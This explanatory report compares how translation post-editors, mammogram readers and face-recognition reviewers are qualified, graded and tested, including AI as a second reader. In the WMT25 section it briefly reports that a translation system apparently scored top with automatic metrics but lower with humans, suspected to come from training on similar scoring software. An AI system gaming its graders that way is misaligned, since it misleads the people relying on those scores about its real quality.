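ISO 18587 (International Organization for Standardization, 2017) defines two levels of post-editing. Light post-editing aims only for a text that readers can understand, while full post-editing aims for one comparable to a human translation.

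Suppose a German manual tells users to let an appliance cool down before they clean it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | The device may be cleaned before the cooling down. |
| After light post-editing | The device may be cleaned only after the cooling down. |
| After full post-editing | Let the appliance cool down before you clean it. |

The light version corrects the dangerous mistake and leaves the clumsy wording.

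GALA, an industry association, also divides post-editors into two tiers. Juniors need a degree in translation or linguistics, or any degree plus two years as a translator. Experts need at least three years of translating and reviewing texts in the subject. GALA appears to assign juniors light post-editing of technical texts that few people will see, and experts full post-editing of marketing material and other prominent texts. A light post-editor still has to catch every error of meaning, and in a technical manual those errors can hurt somebody, though the division makes sense if style is the hard part.

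### What ISO 18587 certifies

ISO 18587 sets requirements for full post-editing and covers light post-editing only in an advisory annex. Before the work starts, the translation company must decide whether the text suits machine translation, given the languages, subject and style. The post-editor corrects errors and makes the text more readable, and a project manager then confirms that the result meets the agreed specifications. The process also includes a stage for feedback.

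The standard also covers post-editors' competences, qualifications and professionalism. According to an online guide for translation companies, *ISO 18587*, a company needs evidence that each post-editor has one of the following:

- a language degree with substantial training in translation
- a degree in another field and two years of professional experience in translation or post-editing
- five years of full-time experience in translation or post-editing

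The guide adds that post-editors need training in correcting machine output. None of the three routes measures how many errors a person catches.

Language companies, freelancers and internal language departments can all obtain an ISO 18587 certificate to show clients that they follow a regulated process (Crossley, *ISO 18587*). An auditor can check that a company keeps records of its post-editors' degrees and follows the required steps, but a client learns little from this about the person who will correct a particular text. To test that person, the company would need known-answer items, which here are machine translations with known errors.

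It is also unclear whether certified companies deliver better translations. Crossley cites no study of this, and none of the evaluations described below compares certified companies with others. A fair test would be to send the same texts to both kinds of company and have translators grade the results without knowing where they came from. Even if certified companies scored higher, the reason might only be that good companies are more likely to seek certification.

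National experts began revising the standard in October 2023, although a formal review in 2022 had left it unchanged. They wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to make clear that the standard covered generative AI. Crossley reported that ISO's rules did not allow this change to an existing standard's title and scope, but the 2026 draft makes it anyway. According to *Translation services* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN, the draft covers "human post-editing of non-human translation output", without the earlier word "full". The scope still excludes how the translation systems work, as BSI's *BS ISO 18587* notes.

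The draft's table of contents, published by DIN (2026), has new sections on project managers' qualifications, continuing professional training, revision of the post-edited text and evaluation of translations. It also has a list of questions for deciding whether a text is suitable. Light post-editing is still in an annex, although Crossley writes that the client's specifications will determine the level of editing. The table of contents lists no test for individual post-editors.

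ISO's experts had hoped to publish the new edition in October 2026, but DIN was collecting public comments on the draft until 11 November, so the 2017 edition was still current then.

### Grading a corrected text

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for grading translations, came out of two EU research projects. Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted it for machine translation at Google in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). The same method works for text that a person has corrected.

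A grader highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error, which may mislead or confuse the reader, carries a penalty of 5 points. A minor error, which is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, carries a penalty of 1 point, or 0.1 if it is only punctuation. Graders can also record a personal preference as neutral, with no penalty. They mark at most five errors in a segment, which is usually one or a few sentences. A segment too garbled to pick out separate errors gets a penalty of 25 points.

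Here is how a grader might score three sentences from the manual:

| Meaning of the original | Translation | Error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the filter cool down. | Let the filter cool down . | Minor, punctuation | 0.1 |
| Never clean it with hot water. | Clean it with hot water. | Major, accuracy | 5 |
| The appliance has a two-year guarantee. | The appliance has two years guarantee. | Minor, grammar | 1 |

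The total is 6.1 points, or about 2.0 per sentence. A light post-editor who restored only the "never" would reduce the total to 1.1.

Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors after trying weights from 1 to 10. They found that 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of translation systems stable and telling the systems apart. The original framework recommended a weight of 10 for major errors and 100 for critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected graders to disagree about it in general texts. A company that translates safety instructions might want to restore the critical level.

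One grader's opinion matters most in rating severity. If a second grader considers the grammar mistake major, the total rises from 6.1 to 10.1, even though both found the same three errors. Freitag and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of three graders. The MQM guidelines also suggest testing graders on a set of texts with known errors.

An MQM score describes the text, so it can be unfair to the person who corrected it. A post-editor who receives a flawless machine translation can get a perfect score without changing anything. Grading the text before and after post-editing and comparing the scores would be fairer.

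The framework components that Freitag and colleagues list do not include a way for post-editors to appeal a grade, though the neutral category should prevent some disputes about taste. The closest thing to an appeal is an experiment in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), in which professional translators reviewed error markings made by themselves, colleagues or software. This gives a second opinion on the grade, but the translator who produced the text has no say in it.

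### Professional translators and crowd workers

In 2018, Hassan et al. claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. According to Freitag et al., Toral et al. and Läubli et al. soon re-examined the claim and showed that professional translators could tell human from machine translations where crowd workers could not. The critics also argued that raters should see whole documents instead of isolated sentences, and that the test should use only texts originally written in the source language.

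Freitag and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, using translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. For Chinese to English, the conference's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine, while professional translators using MQM ranked it ahead of every machine. The method differed as well as the raters, because the crowd workers had judged each translation against another English version rather than the Chinese original.

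A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of qualifications. Crowd workers and professional translators both saw the whole document and scored the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6.

| | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, three human translations | 5.31, 5.20, 5.04 | 5.16, 4.90, 4.32 |
| English to German, best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
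| Chinese to English, two human translations | 5.09, 5.03 | 4.34, 4.29 |
| Chinese to English, best machine translation | 5.11 | 4.03 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowd workers saw little difference between the two kinds. The crowd workers gave especially low ratings to the third German translation, whose writers had paraphrased as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

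This kind of test has no independent answer key, so the professionals' judgment served as the standard. They might simply prefer how other professionals write. The MQM results make this less likely, because graders had to point to specific errors. They found more than twice as many error points in the best German machine translation as in either of the two ordinary human translations.

The professionals also differed in how strictly they graded. For Chinese to English, the strictest of six graders gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. The graders saw partly different documents, but each graded a similar amount of output from every system. A post-editor graded by only one of them could score well or badly depending on the grader.

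### Rater choice and agreement since 2025

Machine translation has improved greatly since then. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation. For most pairs, raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method related to MQM, in which they mark major and minor errors and then score the passage from 0 to 100.

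The organisers used different kinds of raters for different languages. Professional translators or linguists rated six of the 15 language pairs, and the human translation reached the top group in five of them. Toloka's crowd workers, or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students, rated the other nine, and the human translation reached the top group in one. This fits the earlier finding that less qualified raters undervalue human translations, but the languages may also explain some of the difference. For example, professionals rated Icelandic and Estonian, where machine translation was clearly weaker.

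Agreement between raters did not follow their qualifications. All raters for a language pair had one task in common, and Kocmi and colleagues calculated how closely their scores on it correlated. The table shows six of the pairs, all with English as the source language.

| Into | Raters | Correlation | Average scores, worst to best translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 Toloka workers | 0.96 | 0.9 to 78.5 |
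| Bhojpuri | 4 Toloka workers | 0.85 | 1.7 to 94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 experienced translators | 0.69 | 10.5 to 87.5 |
| Japanese | 40 professional translators or linguists | 0.28 | 67.8 to 89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 professional translators or linguists | 0.23 | 70.5 to 88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 Toloka workers | 0.17 | 0.5 to 9.8 |

The correlation seems to depend more on how much the translations differed in quality. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error any Egyptian can see. The Japanese translations were nearly all decent, so the raters disagreed about details. Like Cohen's kappa, the correlation partly reflects the mix of items. One exception is Ukrainian, where the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.64 although all the translations scored between about 80 and 90.

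WMT used to plant quality checks among the translations, but the organisers dropped them in 2025 because they were expensive and unreliable. The identical task that replaced them has no answer key, so it can only measure consistency.

Toloka picked four workers to rate the Serbian translations based on their good record on its platform, and their ratings reached a respectable correlation of 0.57. But a researcher with translation experience found that they had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised translations for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, but inconsistently, with scores from 10 to 90. Only one person checked the markings, though the missed non-existent words are hardly a matter of opinion.

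Professional raters' verdicts can also vary. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge ten Japanese translations of 97 passages from WMT25. The WMT25 raters had ranked the human translation first, but the new group ranked it behind two AI systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, in all four versions of the experiment. The new group saw only some of the texts and had different instructions, which may explain the reversal.

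When these translators saw one translation at a time, their scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points out of 100. When a single translator scored the same text twice, the two scores differed by about 10 points. Showing three translations side by side reduced the gap between translators to 17 points and cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds, but it did not make individual translators more consistent. In a smaller trial, clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with described levels reduced the gap from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Organisations can therefore get somewhat more consistent scores without finding better graders.

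Annotators also only partly agree about where the errors are. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that the errors marked by pairs of annotators overlapped by 59%, which it describes as reasonably good. When a post-editor loses points for an error, a second grader might well not have marked it.

AI systems can now do some of this grading. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes one that locates errors as well as human experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. But developers can train a translation system to get high scores from the software that grades it. In 2025, WMT's automatic scores put a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, while human raters ranked it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this happened because its developers had used similar scoring software in training.

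For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare several translations side by side when judging every submitted system except obviously bad ones. It also reports that, in the task that tests scoring software, any reference translations are now machine translations that people have post-edited or that software has selected and reviewed. If a post-editor misses an error in a reference, scoring software that relies on that reference may penalise a translation that gets the same passage right.

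## Radiologists and AI in breast screening

People who read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, can eventually be checked against a right answer, whereas translators often cannot prove which of two versions is better. A biopsy or several years of follow-up shows whether a woman had cancer. But this answer comes late, and each reader sees few cancers.

Screening programmes invite healthy women for mammograms to find cancers early. Readers decide whether to recall a woman for further tests or give her a normal result. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to about 70 every three years. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). AI could take over some of the reading.

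### Double reading and arbitration

Two readers judge every mammogram in the NHS programme. They may be radiologists, other doctors or specially trained radiographers. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall a woman, to avoid unnecessary recalls. The second reader may already know what the first one decided, according to the NHS guidance *Breast screening*, last updated in March 2024.

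Danish figures show what double reading adds. *Screening mammography* covers 54,808 women screened in the Capital Region of Denmark in 2012 and 2013.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 65.6% | 97.1% | 1,560 |
| Second reader | 61.6% | 97.6% | 1,291 |
| Consensus | 72.0% | 97.6% | 1,288 |

Compared with the first reader alone, the two readers together found 37 more cancers and raised 272 fewer false alarms. The increase in cancers found was about 10%, within the 6% to 15% range that RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* gives.

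Arbitrators form a quality tier above ordinary readers. Two radiographers may read a mammogram together, but anyone who arbitrates alone must work at consultant level. Arbitrators should also have at least two years' experience in breast screening, take part in clinics for recalled women, and regularly review cancers that screening missed. The local director of screening approves them. These rules go back to Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), which rests on expert opinion. The guidance also notes that arbitrators can reduce false alarms but cannot find extra cancers, because they never see a mammogram that both readers cleared.

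Hospitals can add AI to this process in two main ways. If AI replaces the second reader, the steps are:

1. A human reader and the AI system each judge the mammogram.
2. If both clear it, the woman gets a normal result.
3. If they disagree, human arbitrators look at the images, the first reader's notes and the areas that the AI system has marked, and decide whether to recall her.

If AI provides an extra read, the steps are:

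1. Two human readers, and an arbitrator if necessary, decide as usual without seeing the AI system's opinion.
2. If they recall the woman, the AI system's opinion changes nothing.
3. If they clear her but the AI system flags her mammogram, experienced readers look at it again.

Replacing one of the two human readers with AI saves work, but the woman's mammogram no longer gets a second human read. Using AI as an extra reader creates work and can only add recalls, but it gives arbitrators a chance to find cancers that both human readers missed.

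### Do busy readers judge better?

Mammogram readers must usually read a minimum number of cases. The United States requires 960 every two years, or 480 a year, while Australia requires 2,000 a year and European countries at least 5,000, according to Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*. The NHS minimum is 5,000 cases a year, including at least 4,000 from screening and 1,500 as first reader.

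The NHS figure also began as expert opinion, as *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) explains. The paper analysed 759 readers in England between 2014 and 2017 and found that 42% read fewer than 5,000 screening mammograms a year. It also estimated how readers' results as first readers varied with the number of mammograms they read.

| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
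|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Busier readers found as many cancers as other readers with fewer recalls, which suggests better specificity and similar sensitivity. Sensitivity remains uncertain because the data do not include cancers that both readers missed. The data also do not show that practice made the readers better, because centres may give more work to people who already read well.

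Other studies found different results. Of the 14 earlier studies of sensitivity that Gandomkar and colleagues cite, eight found no link with volume, five found that busier readers caught more cancers, and one found a curved relationship. Of the 12 they cite on specificity, five found no link, five found that busier readers did better, one found that they did worse, and one found a curved relationship. National data from Norway suggest an optimum of between 4,000 and 10,000 mammograms a year. Above 10,000, sensitivity tended to fall, possibly because of fatigue and time pressure, according to Michalopoulou, Clauser and colleagues (2023), in *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences*.

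The studies may disagree partly because they compare different ranges of reading volume. Gandomkar and colleagues tested 905 radiologists and breast physicians on sets of 60 cases, 20 of them with cancer. Those who read fewer than 20 mammograms a week caught 75.5% of the cancers, while those who read 20 to 50 caught 84.4%. Reading more than that made little difference to sensitivity, and those who read more than 200 a week caught 85.5%. A study that compares readers above and below 5,000 mammograms a year, or roughly 100 a week, would miss most of this effect. Specificity was about 71% for readers with up to 50 mammograms a week and 77% to 78% for those who read more.

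In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), 28 radiologists in Spain read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who routinely read mammograms had a specificity of 66%, compared with 56% for the others, and the two groups had almost the same sensitivity. Among the routine readers, those who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year did no better than those who read fewer. Routine readers who learned what happened to the women they recalled had higher specificity, but only three of the 21 did not get this feedback, so the comparison depends heavily on those three.

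Minimum volumes can keep out people who rarely read mammograms, but they do little to distinguish among regular readers. Gandomkar and colleagues built a model to predict which readers would score in the top half of their tests. It ranked a better reader above a worse one 68% of the time using only weekly volume and test difficulty, and 78% of the time when it also used factors such as years of experience and hours spent reading.

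### Why it takes 2,770 mammograms to judge a reader

Programmes could judge readers by their results instead, but cancers are so rare that this takes a long time. Burnside, Lin and colleagues calculated the time needed in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (2014). The median American reader found 4.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, and the bottom tenth found fewer than 2.4. The researchers counted a reader as adequate only if the whole 95% confidence interval for their detection rate was at or above 2.4.

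Suppose a radiologist reads 480 mammograms, the American minimum, and finds two cancers. Her rate is 4.2 per 1,000, close to the median. But with the formula that Burnside and colleagues used, the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 16.7 per 1,000, so she could be one of the worst readers in the country or one of the best. If she reads 2,770 mammograms at the median detection rate, she finds about 12 cancers, and the interval narrows to 2.4 to 7.9 per 1,000, which just meets the standard. The average American reader read only 1,777 mammograms a year.

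Even 2,770 is optimistic, because it assumes that the radiologist's results match her true ability. If her true rate is exactly 4.4, her observed rate will fall below that about half the time by chance, and her result will then be uncertain. The standard is also low, since it only separates her from the worst tenth.

Recalls are much more common than cancers, so the recall rate is easier to judge. The median reader recalled 9.7% of women, and the upper limit was 16.8%. A reader with the median rate needs only 120 mammograms to show that their rate is below the limit.

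Burnside and colleagues then checked four radiologists at their own hospital, who read an average of 1,918 screening mammograms a year. One year of data was enough to show that all four had acceptable recall rates, but assessing their cancer detection rates required more. Of the 12 yearly detection rates, five were clearly adequate and seven were uncertain. Two radiologists had a year in which their detection rate fell below 2.4, although all four were clearly adequate over three years. A hospital that judged them on a single year might have sent two good readers for retraining. Pooling several years avoids this, but older results can then mask a recent decline in a reader's skills.

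The NHS compares each reader's cancer detection and recall rates with the national averages every year, and its guidance recommends looking at three years of first reads. First reads are better evidence because second readers often know their colleague's opinion. Readers who recall too many women review their false alarms, and a few may need retraining. At the required 1,500 first reads a year, a reader would take almost two years to reach 2,770, although the number needed in England would differ because readers there find more cancers per 1,000 women.

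### Testing readers on known cancers

Test sets make up for the shortage of cancers in ordinary screening. Gandomkar and colleagues used test sets from the Australian training programme BREAST that had 20 cancers in 60 cases. The median American reader would need to read about 4,500 ordinary mammograms to find 20.

All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which gives them two sets of 60 difficult cases a year, according to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. PERFORMS is a known-answer test, but readers know that they are taking it and that their decisions will not affect a patient.

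Among 452 readers in England, PERFORMS results correlated only weakly with performance in daily work (0.18 for cancer detection and 0.15 for recalls). The scheme does pick out some weaker readers. Those it had flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in their daily work, compared with 7.9 for the rest. Chance affects both the short tests and the real detection rates, which probably accounts for some of the weak correlation. A poor score is therefore reason to look more closely at a reader's work, but not enough reason to ban them from reading.

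Such tests may also help readers learn. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set on features that do not need a recall. Chen, James and colleagues report that the 317 readers who took regular tests before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. But the regular tests may have differed in difficulty, and a lower recall rate in a test may not carry over to the clinic. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers in their clinical work. Readers with higher sensitivity in the test tended to improve their cancer detection more, with a correlation of 0.69, while those with higher specificity tended to improve less. These results may help a programme predict who will improve, but they do not show that the test caused the improvement.

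Regular testing is less common elsewhere in Europe. In the survey by Michalopoulou, Clauser and colleagues, 28% of 251 radiologists from 34 countries took part in performance tests, although 76% were willing to take a compulsory one. Radiologists who care about testing may have been more likely to answer.

### AI as the second reader

A reader can do well on an ordinary test set and still be poor at deciding when an AI system is right. The 22 readers in the study by Warren and colleagues all held NHS accreditation and had an average of 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. They watched a ten-minute video and saw 100 training cases, each with the AI system's decision and the right answer.

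The study used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, so the researchers knew who had later developed cancer. They excluded some women, mainly because the AI system could not handle their images, which left 45,602. They compared the original two human readers with a team made up of the original first reader and an AI system built by Google, which also employed some of the researchers. Whenever either team's decisions called for arbitration, a pair of the 22 readers decided the case together, for a total of 8,732 arbitrations.

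Most earlier studies had simulated arbitration, for example by assuming that arbitrators would treat AI flags as they had treated human ones. In this study, real arbitrators saw the AI system's marks and could accept or dismiss them.

The researchers counted 723 women as having cancer because they were diagnosed within 39 months. These cases include cancers found between screenings or at the next one. No reader could have seen many of these at the time, so a sensitivity of about 50% is normal.

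| | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

"Before arbitration" means that at least one of the two readers marked the woman for recall. By that measure, the team with AI flagged about 70 more of the women with cancer than the human team did. After arbitration, it recalled only about nine more. The final difference in sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 3.2, so AI may not have improved sensitivity. The study met its goal of showing that AI was no more than five percentage points worse on sensitivity or specificity.

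AI halved the number of initial readings by people. The reduction was 46% when women whose images the AI system could not read were included, because they still needed two human readers. Arbitration increased by 53% overall. It rose by 142%, from 891 cases to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the other centre, which already arbitrated every recall.

Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. These figures appear to leave out the time that arbitration already took without AI. If the starting total includes it, the savings are about 33% and 34%. Images that the AI system cannot read would reduce the savings slightly further.

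### When arbitrators overrule a correct opinion

The arbitrators overruled the AI system in 93 cases in which it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. The original screening found cancer in 13 of these women. The other 80 were diagnosed later, so acting on the AI system's flags could have led to earlier diagnoses.

Arbitrators also overruled human readers who were right. The sensitivity figures imply that, with two human readers, arbitrators decided not to recall about 56 women with cancer whom at least one reader had wanted to recall. With one human reader and the AI system, the figure was about 117. The AI system had flagged 93 of these women, and only the human reader had flagged the other 24 or so.

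Arbitration also prevented false alarms, which have to be weighed against these losses. The arbitrators overruled the AI system in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases (74%) where it flagged a healthy woman. But they also overruled it for 80 of the roughly 105 women it flagged whose cancers came to light later, or about three-quarters. They seem to have had little ability to tell these early warnings from false alarms.

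The warnings were often hard to use. Of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was known, the AI system marked the wrong place in 36, and marked both the cancer and a harmless spot in another 20. It marked only the cancer in 24. In the remaining four cases, the woman had several cancers and the system found one. An arbitrator who sees nothing at the marked spot has good reason to clear the woman, even if she turns out to have cancer elsewhere.

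Earlier mammograms probably misled some arbitrators. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of the cases that the team with AI sent to arbitration. The AI system did not use earlier images, so an arbitrator who saw no change since the last screening might reasonably have distrusted it. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI system, the second-lowest of five options.

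### GEMINI's senior panel

An extra read by an AI system led to more cancer diagnoses in Aberdeen. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation covering 10,889 women screened there in 2023. Two readers judged each mammogram as usual, with a third if they disagreed. None of them saw the output of the AI system, Mia.

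Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. Two or three senior readers, from a pool of five with at least five years' experience, then reviewed each case together. They could see the areas Mia had marked and were told to recall women with subtle signs as well as obvious ones. They recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra read increased the total by 10.4%.

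The panel dismissed 96% of Mia's flags, most often because the area looked the same as on earlier mammograms. It spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases. About one in five of the women the panel recalled had cancer, much the same proportion as among women recalled in routine screening at the centre.

The arbitrator had already cleared four of the 11 cancers during ordinary arbitration. Arbitrators can therefore miss cancers that they have looked at specifically, and another look can correct some of these mistakes. We don't know how many cancers the panel itself dismissed, because the three years of follow-up were not complete. The London results suggest that it may have dismissed some.

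On its own, the extra read increased the number of recalls by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6%. De Vries and colleagues simulated a combined system to offset this, in which Mia also replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both cleared a mammogram. They calculated that this would keep all 11 extra cancers, leave the recall rate almost unchanged and cut the number of human readings by 31%. That figure assumes that one person does each extra review. The saving would be 25% with two people and 19% with three, and three is closer to what the panel in Aberdeen did. The simulation also assumes that readers would work just as carefully if they knew that AI might be the only other reader.

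### Second readers who know that AI read first

People may judge an opinion differently if they know it came from AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in Strasbourg, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either an AI system or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists read second, saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. The researchers chose at random who read first and whether to tell the second reader if the first was AI or a person.

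Second readers who knew that AI had read first corrected one of its errors in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. They had already seen figures on the AI system's accuracy, so knowing that it had read first also gave them a rough idea of how far to trust the first reading. The statistical test for this comparison treated each reading as independent, although the same women appeared repeatedly, which makes the result look more certain than it is. An analysis that allowed for the repetition also found that final decisions were better when second readers knew who had read first, but it combined AI and human first readers.

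Despite the risk of automation bias, the second readers corrected the AI system's errors more readily than their colleagues' errors. After accounting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI. The AI system's false alarms may have been easier to recognise. For example, second readers rejected 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps.

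The radiologists also rejected 13 correct AI marks, but no correct marks by a human first reader. Seven of these rejections came when they knew that AI had read first and six when they did not, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Most of the cancers they dismissed were small or faint, and false marks elsewhere in the images may have distracted them.

The AI system's first readings were weaker than the radiologists', and greater scrutiny did not make up for this. The system raised many more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5% compared with 84.5% for the radiologists.

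| First reader | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI system | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The experiment is better evidence of how the two conditions differ than of what would happen in a clinic. More than a third of the women had cancer, which may have made the radiologists unusually alert, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison. There was also no arbitration, so the second reader alone could overrule a correct first opinion.

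### Separating AI, arbitration and seniority

The London study gives the clearest evidence of what AI contributes, because the same group of arbitrators worked with both teams. Replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by about a third, with no clear change in accuracy. AI also flagged more cancers, but the arbitrators dismissed most of the extra ones.

The high specificity came from arbitration. Before arbitration, the team with AI had lower specificity than the other team, and afterwards the two were almost equal. Arbitration also removed the difference between the two centres, whose human readers had begun with different recall habits. However, arbitrators wrongly dismissed some cancers, and they dismissed more of them when AI had flagged them.

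There is much less evidence for seniority. In *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms*, Chen, James and colleagues (2023) found that 17.5% of the women recalled by NHS readers with more than ten years' experience had cancer, compared with 14.9% for readers with five years or less. Radiographers did as well as radiologists. Experience may have improved the readers, or the weaker ones may have given up reading sooner. The figures also cover only ordinary reading, not arbitration or decisions about when to trust AI.

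GEMINI cannot separate the effects of AI and seniority. The panel found 11 extra cancers using AI marks, but its members were also experienced, worked in groups and were told to recall women with subtle signs. Any of these could have helped, as could looking at the same images again. To find out how much AI and seniority each contributed, researchers would have to give the same mammograms to senior and junior panels, with and without AI marks, and have them all use the same standard for recall.

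## Staff who check face-recognition matches

Passport offices and police forces use face-recognition software to search large collections of photographs. A staff member submits a picture, such as a new passport photo or a frame from a security camera. The software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, often with a similarity score for each. A person then decides whether any of them shows the same person as the submitted picture. A passport officer who misses a match may let a fraudster get a second passport under another name, and an innocent person may go to jail if a police officer accepts a false match.

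Many organisations divide this work between two tiers. Facial reviewers check many faces quickly, often alongside other duties. Facial examiners compare faces feature by feature, which can take days or weeks, and some testify in court. Some police forces also use super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces.

### Why candidate lists are hard

Comparing strangers' faces is difficult even without software. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photo cards with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else.

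Software makes the task harder because it picks out lookalikes, and a larger collection contains closer ones. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people identify faces among these lookalikes. For each photo of a real applicant, they used the Australian passport office's software to find the eight most similar faces among more than a million passport photos. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring lookalike with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

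| Group | People | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers checked about 60 such lists a day at work but did no better than untrained people. "No match" was correct for half of the lists, so both groups would have scored slightly higher by giving that answer every time, although they would have caught no fraud. The time limit was probably not the main problem, since students without one got only about 42% right in an earlier experiment.

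The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as the others to say there was no match. Length of service did not predict accuracy in either group of staff, and individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

Participants did slightly worse with white faces (48% correct) than with others (52%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and may have found closer lookalikes.

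Matches are much rarer at work than in this test. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, so reviewers may overlook a larger share of matches at work. The researchers suggest adding known matches to everyday lists to find out whether they do.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

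*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared a wider range of people, using 20 difficult pairs of photos instead of candidate lists. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The scores below give the chance that someone rates a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect performance would score 1.

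| Group or algorithm | People | Score (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | – | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | – | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | – | 0.85 and 0.96 |

The students did the test in one session, while everyone else had three months, so having less time may explain part of the students' low score. Fingerprint examiners are a fairer comparison for the face specialists because they also had three months and had forensic training, but not in faces. All three groups of face specialists outscored the fingerprint examiners. The differences between the specialist groups were not statistically significant, and each group included at least one person who scored below the typical student.

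Averaging several people's ratings raised the median score to a perfect 1 with four examiners or three super-recognisers. Ten students together reached only 0.88, less than a typical examiner working alone. One examiner combined with the best algorithm also had a median score of 1, and did better than two examiners together. Combining an examiner with the weakest algorithm brought no improvement. The test had only 20 pairs, so a perfect score does not mean that these combinations would make no errors in real cases.

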